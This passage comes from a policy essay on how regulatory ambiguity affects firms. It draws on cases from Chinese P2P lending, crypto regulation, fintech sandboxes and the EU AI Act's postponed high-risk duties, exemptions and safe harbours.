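American platforms had to satisfy regulators much earlier than Chinese ones. *How Disruptive is Financial Technology?* (2026) reports that some states let a platform take money from residents only after it had convinced officials that it checked borrowers' claims and protected investors from fraud. *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole* (Xu, Taylor and Ren) cites a figure showing that two companies, Prosper and LendingClub, arranged 98% of American P2P loans. Neither guaranteed repayment. The comparison supports checking firms before they launch, although American lenders also had better information about borrowers. In 2014, 89% of American adults had a credit score, compared with a third of Chinese adults.

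### Crypto-assets and rule by lawsuit

Crypto-assets are digital tokens that people can trade without a bank. In the United States, the rules for selling a token depend largely on whether it is a security, like a share, because a company must register securities and disclose its finances before selling them to the public. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court set in 1946, a deal is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

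Around 2017, start-ups raised billions of dollars by selling new tokens in initial coin offerings. Many said their tokens were more like tickets for a future service than shares. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that tokens could be securities, but it wrote no dedicated rules for them. Over the following years it set policy mainly by suing companies. China, by contrast, banned coin offerings in September 2017.

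Lawsuits clarified the law slowly. In July 2023 a federal judge ruled that the company Ripple had broken securities law when it sold its token to institutions, but not when it sold the token to the public on exchanges. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, whose tokens had collapsed the year before. Six years after the SEC's warning, a company could still cite a ruling on either side of whether the type of buyer mattered.

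Crypto lending allows an unusually direct comparison of how companies responded to regulatory ambiguity. In 2021 Coinbase, a large listed exchange, planned to pay customers interest on tokens they lent through it. It consulted the SEC and dropped the product before launch when the SEC threatened to sue. Celsius, a younger company, was already paying interest on customers' tokens. State regulators moved against it in September 2021, but it kept operating until it froze withdrawals in June 2022. It went bankrupt a month later, owing customers about $4.7 billion.

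Coinbase, the company with more to lose, held back, as the sorting argument predicts. It had also consulted the SEC first, which gave the agency a chance to stop it. Regulators give careless firms a head start when they respond faster to companies that consult them than to companies that don't.

Ambiguity was only part of the reason for the harm. Celsius's founder later pleaded guilty to fraud, which would have been illegal whether or not the company was selling securities, although registration might have exposed its finances sooner. Vague law was also only part of the reason banks stayed out of crypto. From 2022 to January 2025, the SEC told companies, in fairly clear accounting guidance, to record customers' crypto-assets as liabilities on their own balance sheets, which made storing them expensive for banks.

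The EU instead wrote a dedicated law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied to exchanges and other service providers since 30 December 2024. These companies need a licence from one member state, which lets them operate throughout the EU. Companies that were already operating legally could continue without a licence until 1 July 2026 at the latest, unless a regulator refused them one sooner. Member states could shorten this period, and the Netherlands allowed only six months.

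This temporary exemption rewarded early entry, but much less than the AI Act's lasting exemption does. A company that opened shortly before the cut-off gained at most 18 months and then had to meet the same standards as everyone else, so it had little reason to build a business that could never get a licence.

MiCA also changed which products Europeans could buy. Its rules for stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, took effect in June 2024. Circle obtained authorisation for its dollar token, but Tether, which issues the largest one, did not apply. Major exchanges then stopped offering Tether's token to European customers, so the clear rule favoured the company willing to comply over its larger rival.

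The United States changed course on crypto in 2025. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February. In July, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which requires stablecoin issuers to back their tokens fully with cash or similarly safe assets, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to divide oversight of other tokens between two regulators. Any growth in crypto business since then is a poor measure of the effect of clearer rules, because American policy became friendlier at the same time. In the EU, MiCA made the rules both clearer and stricter, so if the number of crypto companies falls, strictness may be the reason.

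Researchers could compare member states to partly separate the effect of the licence requirements from the effect of companies' expectations. The requirements are the same across the EU, but countries ended the transition on different dates. If companies left each country as its transition ended, the licence requirement probably drove them out. If they started leaving everywhere when the EU adopted the text, they were reacting to what they expected. To see whether the market became safer, researchers would also need to know how much customers lost at the companies that left and at those that stayed.

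### Sandboxes and the money they attract

A regulatory sandbox reduces ambiguity for one firm at a time. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first in 2016. According to *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018), a firm in the sandbox tries its product on real customers, usually for three to six months, without having to meet all the normal requirements at once. The FCA agrees the number of customers and the safeguards in advance, and the firm must tell customers about the test and any compensation available.

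*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the UK scheme. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% (for example, from 20% to 30%). They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

The FCA chose which firms entered the sandbox, so their success may partly reflect that selection. Suppose 60% of promising firms and 30% of weak ones would raise money without help. In a market split evenly between the two, 45% of firms would raise money. If the FCA admitted four promising firms for every weak one, 54% of its entrants would raise money even if the sandbox did nothing. A simple comparison would make it look as if the sandbox had increased firms' chances of raising money by 20%.

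Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that entered later, since the FCA judged both good enough to admit. The method is weaker if firms apply when they are about to seek money anyway. A start-up that has just finished its product may enter the sandbox and approach investors in the same month, and the first step may not have caused the second.

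A sandbox could plausibly help firms raise money in two ways. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that investors may find it hard to judge a new financial product when the rules are unsettled. A place in the sandbox shows them that a regulator has looked at the product. The firm may also learn what the law requires of it. Only the second effect reduces ambiguity. The first could help even if the rules were perfectly clear, because investors might still be unsure about the product.

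*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence that the sandbox's benefits spread beyond its participants. If so, comparing participants with outsiders would understate its total effect. Fenwick and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that countries with more active approaches to fintech regulation attract more investment, but governments may be more willing to set up sandboxes where the industry is already strong.

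None of these results shows that sandboxes reduce harm. Capital, survival and patents measure how well a firm is doing, and a harmful firm can still raise enormous sums, as Ezubao did until shortly before it collapsed. Customer limits do restrict how many people a firm can harm during a test, but they end with the test, and a firm that leaves with more capital can reach more people. To find out whether sandboxes reduce harm, researchers would have to track complaints, compensation and losses for several years after firms left the sandbox, and compare them with those at similar firms that never entered.

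A sandbox also needs staff. Several people whom Chen, Deakin and colleagues interviewed liked the British model but doubted that it would work in China. A lawyer in Shenzhen said that regulators there were overloaded and feared blame if a test went wrong. Where regulation is ambiguous because too few people are available to enforce the law, a sandbox needs the time of those same people.

### Ambiguity, easy money or fraud?

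In both China and crypto, risky companies flourished where starting one cost little, customers bore the losses, and nobody checked the business first. Regulatory ambiguity can't be the only explanation, because it existed in China for years before the boom. No regulator was responsible for P2P platforms from 2007 onwards, yet founders opened only 163 by the end of 2012. They opened 5,331 in the next three years.

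Financial conditions explain the timing better. According to Ding and colleagues, the sector took off after a crisis in informal lending in 2011 left small businesses short of credit. The government held down the interest banks paid on savings, and most platforms offered returns of 12% to 24% a year, compared with 3.3% at commercial banks. Huang, Li and Wang (2019) studied loan applications to one platform and found that looser monetary policy led to riskier lending, mainly because of a search for higher returns.

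Clear, strict rules for banks also pushed business onto the unregulated platforms. *Can Technology Undermine Macroprudential Regulation?* (Braggion, Manconi and Zhu, 2018) found that when several Chinese cities reduced how much buyers could borrow against a home in 2013, P2P lending in those cities rose relative to others. Borrowers seem to have used the platforms to get around the limit.

The government's attitude may have mattered as much as the lack of clear rules. Ding and colleagues think that officials deliberately left platforms alone after 2012 because they wanted them to finance small businesses. Founders who understood this had reason to expect lenient treatment, so the boom may partly have been a response to a lax policy that was fairly easy to predict.

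The years after 2015 provide better evidence about ambiguity. The rules were still unclear, and the registration requirements were arguably more confusing than having none. But founders now expected officials to act against platforms that fell short, and they opened only 1,393 new ones in the next three years. Ezubao's collapse may have deterred some founders, but it did not reduce demand for long, since lending kept growing until 2017. The contrast suggests that unclear rules encourage entry when enforcement seems unlikely and discourage it when enforcement seems likely.

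Clear policy does not by itself keep out risky borrowers or firms. Li, in *Essays on the Economics of Peer-to-Peer Lending*, reports that when the UK announced a tax-free savings account for P2P loans, high-risk borrowers entered the market and lenders lost money. The policy was clear, but it drew in money without making the loans safer.

Some established companies did enter the unsettled markets. The insurer Ping An backed Lufax, one of China's largest platforms, which won approval to start a consumer finance business as the authorities closed the rest of the sector. This fits the earlier finding that influential companies may be comfortable with uncertainty that drives out smaller ones. Huang reports that institutional investors played a larger part in the American and British markets, where rules were tighter, but better credit records may have attracted them as much as clearer law did.

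The AI products most like Chinese P2P platforms are those that a small company can launch cheaply, that come with promises users can't check, and that no authority examines before launch. A companion chatbot fits this description better than a surgical robot does.

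## When and how governments should act

A government that doesn't know whether a product is harmful can gain by waiting, just as a firm can, because it may learn more before it commits. Suppose a rule for AI hiring tools would cost firms €3 million a year, and the tools have a one-in-four chance of doing €10 million of harm a year by rejecting qualified applicants. The government will find out in a year whether they do. Acting now would cost firms €3 million over that year to prevent an expected €2.5 million of harm, so waiting is better by €0.5 million.

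This assumes that the government can stop the harm as soon as it learns of it. If employers depended on the tools and half the harm continued for four more years, waiting would add 0.25 × 5 × 4 = 5 of expected harm, and acting now would be better. But rules can be hard to reverse too. If a rule on harmless tools took four extra years to repeal, acting now would add 0.75 × 3 × 4 = 9 of expected cost, and waiting would be better again. The right time to act depends on whether the product or the rule is harder to reverse, and governments can make both easier to reverse.

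### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

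Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they read his remedies. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they can correct cheaply, to keep alternatives available, and to favour many small units over a few large ones. An employer that uses software to sort CVs could follow this advice by having its recruiters keep reading some CVs themselves, so that they could take over if the software turned out to discriminate. The employer would have to pay for some duplicated work.

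*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience and finds it real but less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording suggests. Regulators have done well when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm. They let millions of polluting cars onto the road before requiring cleaner ones, but they already understood exhaust fumes and eventually caught up. This worked because the early damage was reversible. They have struggled most with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

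On this view, a government has less reason to wait before regulating software that sorts CVs than before writing detailed rules for a general-purpose model. Hiring discrimination is a familiar harm, and a regulator can compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants without understanding how the software works. General-purpose models fit the article's hardest category. However, some of their harms are so severe that waiting to understand them could be a mistake.

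### How quickly to adopt a technology that may be harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can use a safe old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

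A planner who wants the most output after subtracting damage should switch a sector to the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. The bracketed term is what the sector would lose in that case, given damage δ and discount rate ρ.

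In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, with an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster occurs, their formula gives these times:

| | New technology grows 0.6 points a year faster | New technology grows 1.8 points a year faster |
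|---|---|---|
| First sector should adopt | 18 years | 9 years |
| Half of sectors should have adopted | 35 years | 48 years |
| All sectors should have adopted | 43 years | 59 years |
| All sectors adopt if firms decide | 31 years | 40 years |

When a technology grows faster, it is worth starting to adopt it earlier but finishing later. Its possible damage grows along with its benefits, and so much of its value lies in the distant future that a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

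Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. (The last row assumes that a sector doing four units of damage bears two.) They may also adopt in the wrong order, starting with the most harmful uses if those cost firms the least. A tax at the same rate for every sector would slow adoption but could not change that order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by banning the technology in the most harmful sectors until a set date and leaving other sectors free to adopt it. They call this policy a "regulatory sandbox", although it has little in common with the supervised trials usually called by that name.

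The dates are only illustrations. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that nobody can prevent misuse. Both assumptions may make waiting look better than it is. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use a technology safely, which would favour trials in a few sectors.

The model also leaves out uncertainty about the law, so it can justify slower adoption but not vague rules as a way to achieve it. Vague rules would match the planner's schedule only if they delayed the most harmful uses longest. But a lasting exemption like the AI Act's gives the makers of the most harmful products the most reason to hurry.

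### Early rules, waiting and acting in stages

The strongest case for early rules is that some harm can't be undone and some products become hard to withdraw. Character.AI offered its chatbots to teenagers for more than three years before restricting their use, and Chinese lending platforms lost much of their customers' money before regulators were ready. In both cases, governments could have acted to protect children or savers from a familiar danger without fully understanding the technology.

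In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) responds to the objection that a country would lose its lead in AI by regulating early. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead a country gains by dropping safeguards may soon disappear. Abiri also argues that clear rules speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. This argument is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and early rules for a new technology are seldom clear.

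The best argument for waiting is that legislators may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline. If legislators had passed the proposal unchanged, the Act would have lacked that chapter when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

Legislators can allow for such surprises by writing in general terms, but this also creates ambiguity. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, considers the Act an answer to Collingridge's dilemma because it came before AI was entrenched, and finds its application uncertain for much the same reason. Early action can replace doubt about whether a rule will come with doubt about what it means, which may last for years.

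Acting in stages avoids some of these problems. A government could start with cheap duties that produce information, such as registering hiring tools and reporting serious mistakes, and add expensive ones, such as independent audits, if the reports justify them. It could immediately ban uses that might cause severe and permanent harm. But developers who see the first stage will expect the second, and if the second exempts existing products, they have a reason to launch before it takes effect. A government that acts in stages therefore needs to decide from the start how to treat existing products.

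### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities, as well as a lack of guidance. The final law also cited the first two reasons. The Commission feared that these delays would raise costs and slow innovation. Less than nine months before the deadline, it listed a dozen sets of guidance it still had to write, including guidance on what counts as a "substantial modification". It estimated that its whole package of changes would save €297 million to €433 million.

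The Commission did no impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options to compare. But legislators could have postponed the duties while keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for exemption. Developers would still have had the extra 16 months to comply, but a CV sorter launched during those months would have had to meet the requirements from December 2027.

The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements and the systems they covered would stay the same. But it overlooked the delay, which will leave job applicants without the Act's protection for 16 more months, and for longer if the tool used to reject them is exempt.

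European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and eight other organisations argue against the postponement in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They warn of a rush to launch and say the postponement doesn't create legal certainty, which needed timely guidance, usable compliance tools and properly funded authorities. This would have been good advice in 2024, but by the time they published it in June 2026, nobody could have produced the missing standards before August.

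Their other argument is about how companies will treat future laws. EDRi warns that if companies can get a law reopened before it applies, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* similarly describes a second chance for powerful companies to weaken rules they dislike. A developer that had paid to make its CV sorter compliant by August 2026 gained nothing over a rival that had bet on a delay, so both have a reason to bet on one next time.

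Others thought the EU had done too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk requirements excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports a warmer response from banks. Their approval is weak evidence that ambiguity was the problem, because banks would also welcome a delay to a clear duty.

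The postponement removed doubt about the start date but left most other doubts unresolved. In July 2026 the Commission had not yet issued guidelines on the high-risk requirements, risk management and quality management, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If standards and guidelines are still missing in mid-2027, developers will have good reason to expect another delay.

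### American moves against state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but Abiri notes that it never became law. President Trump's executive order and the House and Senate drafts have since kept the future of state laws in doubt.

A pending federal bill that might override a state rule makes the hiring tool more valuable, but it can still leave a cautious developer waiting. Suppose the bill has a 60% chance of cancelling whatever rule the state adopts, which cuts the chance of a strict rule from 50% to 20%. Launching now is then worth 3.73 and waiting is worth 4.36, so the developer still waits. It would launch immediately only if the chance of a strict rule fell below about 2.5%. Congress can end the wait by voting on the bill, whether it passes or fails.

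The same bill could make other companies careless, because a vague state law that may disappear before anyone enforces it has much the same effect as a weakly enforced one.

Whether overriding state laws creates certainty depends on what replaces them. A single federal rule would spare companies from tracking fifty legislatures, but the Senate draft's duty of care would leave courts to decide how much testing is enough. The House draft's three-year suspension would be clear while it lasted. Near its end, developers would face the earlier uncertainty again, and they might rush to launch products if they expected the returning state laws to exempt existing ones.

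The White House accord's commitments are voluntary, but its signatories have accepted dates only weeks away, whereas legislators moved the dates for the AI Act's binding duties. The accord's dates let outsiders check whether each company has kept its commitments, but it is unclear what happens if one hasn't. The accord also covers only six companies and leaves state laws in place, so a small maker of hiring tools can't use it to work out its own duties.

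### Cut-off dates and interim duties

If the government sets the cut-off for exemption at the day it announces the rule, nobody can rush to launch before it. In the hiring example, this lowers the value of launching now from 5.55 with a certain exemption to 1, which is less than the 2.73 from waiting.

An early cut-off for exemptions will lead developers of harmless tools to wait as well. It also requires a clear announcement. The AI Act changed so much during three years of negotiation that a cut-off in April 2021 would have denied exemption to developers who could not have known what the law would require. Because legislators debate in public, some firms will anticipate the announcement and launch before it. A reasonable compromise is to set the cut-off at the date when legislators publish a text that describes the main duties.

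A temporary exemption for existing tools is a milder alternative. If the exemption from a strict rule ended after five years, launching now would be worth about the same to the developer as waiting, as it would be under a late penalty. If it ended sooner, the developer would be better off waiting. The EU already limits its exemption this way for systems intended for public authorities, and could do the same for private customers.

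Interim duties apply between the announcement and the start of the full rule. To cancel the advantage of a guaranteed exemption, they would have to cost the developer 2.82 (5.55 minus 2.73), so a duty to keep records or report mistakes won't stop a rush to deploy. Such a duty could still reduce the harm from a rush, because regulators would learn which tools were failing and developers would know they were being monitored.

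### Should existing products have to meet new rules?

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that governments should generally not protect firms from losses caused by a desirable change in the law. A firm gets no compensation when customers stop wanting its product, and Kaplow saw no good reason to treat legal change differently. Compensation, exemptions and delays encourage firms to invest in things that a sensible government may later restrict.

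Suppose the strict rule for the hiring tool would prevent harm to applicants worth 12. With a guaranteed exemption, the developer launches and expects to gain 5.55, but the expected harm is 0.5 × 12/1.1 = 5.45. The launch is worth only 0.09 to society, compared with 2.73 for waiting, which the developer would have chosen without the exemption.

Steven Shavell, another legal economist, gave a reason for exemptions in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008): changing an existing product may cost far more than designing a new one differently. Suppose a safeguard prevents harm worth 3 and costs 1 to build into a new surgical robot, but 5 to add to one already in a hospital. New robots should have the safeguard, but adding it to old ones would cost 2 more than the harm it prevents.

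The two arguments conflict because they apply at different times. Before the launch, the government wants developers to expect no exemption. A developer that saw more than a 20% chance of having to make the later change would build in the safeguard, since 20% of 5 is 1. After the launch, the government is better off granting the exemption. Developers who foresee this won't believe the earlier threat to refuse it.

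Shavell's argument is strong for surgical robots and weaker for software that developers update every few months. The AI Act nevertheless gives CV-sorting software and AI in regulated products the same kind of exemption. Legislators could instead exempt existing products only from requirements that are expensive to meet after a product is built. For example, a developer can't easily replace an old model's training data, but it can test the model and report the results.

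Applying a new duty to an existing product is different from punishing past conduct. A rule requiring every CV-sorting tool in use from December 2027 to pass an accuracy test would not penalise anyone for having sold one in 2025. Fining sellers for those sales would be much harder to defend, because they could no longer do anything to avoid the fine.

### Precise rules or general standards

Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares laws that specify in advance what people must do with laws that leave this to be decided after people act. "Test every hiring tool on 500 past applications" is a rule, while "Test hiring tools adequately" is a standard in the legal sense, not the technical one. A rule takes the government more work to write, but a standard makes more work for everyone else, since each firm has to work out what it means and a court may have to do so again.

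Precise rules are therefore better value when many firms face the same question. Suppose that deciding how many applications a developer should test would cost €5 million, and that the resulting rule would save each developer €40,000 in legal advice. The rule would pay for itself once it covered 125 developers. For a type of surgical robot that three companies make, judging each case would be cheaper.

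Kaplow's comparison favours precise rules for common products such as CV sorters and credit-scoring tools. Such rules also help developers take the right amount of care, because a developer that knows the requirement has less reason to give up on meeting it or to test far more than necessary. The main difficulty for AI is that a rule may go out of date before the government has recovered the cost of writing it.

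### Guidance and safe harbours

Guidance reduces ambiguity without a new law and shortens the wait for cautious firms. If the government announced today, instead of in a year, which hiring rule it would adopt, the developer would launch immediately under the lenient rule and never under the strict one. Its expected gain would be 0.5 × 5.55 = 2.77, barely more than the 2.73 it gets by waiting. Most of the benefit would go to employers and applicants, who would get a harmless tool a year earlier. Developers may therefore lobby less for prompt guidance than its public value justifies.

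A safe harbour protects a firm that follows a named standard. The AI Act's presumption of compliance is one, but most of the harmonised standards it depends on are still missing, and the Commission has not requested any for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission presents the voluntary code of practice as a comparable tool, but only a harmonised standard gives firms the legal presumption.

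The earlier example of a vague law, with a standard deviation of 5, shows how a safe harbour changes how much care firms take. In the table, the safe harbour is assumed to protect firms completely.

| Most the firm can lose | Care under the vague law alone | With a safe harbour at 10 units | With a safe harbour at 14 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 10 | 14 |
| 40 | 17.6 | 10 | 14 |

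If the safe harbour is set at 10 units, the start-up takes care, because complying costs less than the 11.7 it would otherwise expect to pay in penalties. The better-known companies, however, can then take less care. If the safe harbour is set at 14, complying costs the start-up more than the expected penalties, so it ignores the standard. A moderate standard can therefore protect the public better than a demanding one if the least careful firms do most of the harm, because those firms are more likely to follow it.

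Much depends on who writes the standard. An established company could favour tests that it already passes and that its rivals can't afford. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in the organisations that draft the AI standards. A safe harbour can also reward paperwork. If the accuracy standard explains how to document an error rate but doesn't limit that rate, a developer could follow the standard and still sell a poor tool.

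### AI sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm can learn how the law applies to its own product, and regulators can supervise pilots on real people. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation. The original deadline was August 2026, and the new one is 2 August 2027, according to FPF's timeline. If a country opens its sandbox on that day, developers of hiring tools will have four months to use it before their duties begin.

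Ahern doubts that AI sandboxes will attract many developers. Financial technology sandboxes often helped firms whose products did not fit existing law, and some regulators relaxed the rules for them. AI sandboxes help firms comply with a law written for AI, and cannot relax it. Developers also leave without the presumption of compliance they could get by following a harmonised standard, and they may worry about revealing trade secrets. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith do avoid fines under the Act, but they can still be liable for harm to others.

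National sandboxes could add to the ambiguity. If Spain's regulator accepted a test that Germany's rejected, a developer couldn't rely on either answer across the EU. Ahern warns that firms may seek out the most lenient sandbox, and wants the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to coordinate the sandboxes. Regulators could also publish their answers, with trade secrets removed, so that developers outside the sandbox can learn what "appropriate" accuracy meant for a similar tool.

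Ahern also notes that sandboxes take a lot of staff time to help a few firms, and that there is little research on how well they work. The Commission's proposal included an EU-level sandbox from 2028. It estimated that running the sandbox and supervising more AI systems would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Where regulators are very short of staff, written guidance will probably reduce more ambiguity than a sandbox for the same money.

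### Fixed review dates

A review date makes a rule easier to correct, which reduces the expected loss from acting early. In the example at the start of this section, letting the rule lapse after a year if the tools proved harmless would avoid the expected loss of 9 from slow repeal. Acting now would again be the better choice if harm from the tools would otherwise continue for years.

Reviews also create doubt, and a developer may delay a launch until it knows the outcome. A fixed schedule limits this because developers know when they will learn more, while reopening the rules unexpectedly suggests that any of them may change at any time. AlgorithmWatch complains that legislators added the new ban on sexual deepfakes through the July amendment instead of using the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its bans. A government could reassure firms further by limiting each review to named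 questions and promising a minimum notice period before any change applies.

### Clear rules that are lax or wrong

A clear rule does not protect anyone if it demands too little. In the earlier example of 100 developers, total harm was 100 under a clear and adequate requirement and 240 under a vague one. If the law clearly required no care, all 100 would launch and each would do 4 units of harm, for a total of 400. People who expect a clear law to be weak may therefore reasonably prefer a vague one.

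The July amendment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change clarifies a law or weakens it. EDRi objects that the amendment's new definition of "safety component" makes it possible to present a system that affects workers' safety as an efficiency tool. If EDRi is right, the amendment narrowed the law without making its scope much clearer.

A precise rule can also preserve an early mistake. Suppose regulators require a test that misses the most common fault in CV sorters, so passing it cuts each developer's harm only from 4 units to 3. All 100 developers would pass and launch, and total harm would be 300, more than under the vague law. No developer would have a legal reason to look for the fault, and regulators would lose the room to learn, which Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see as a benefit of general wording.

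Vague rules are an unreliable way for a government to keep its options open, because they mainly restrain firms that have something to lose. A government can be precise about the start date, the enforcing authority, the treatment of existing products and the evidence that a developer must keep, even when it doesn't yet know what error rate to allow. It can also keep a general duty alongside any specific test. A developer whose CV sorter passed the test would still have to fix it if the developer knew that it rejected qualified older applicants.
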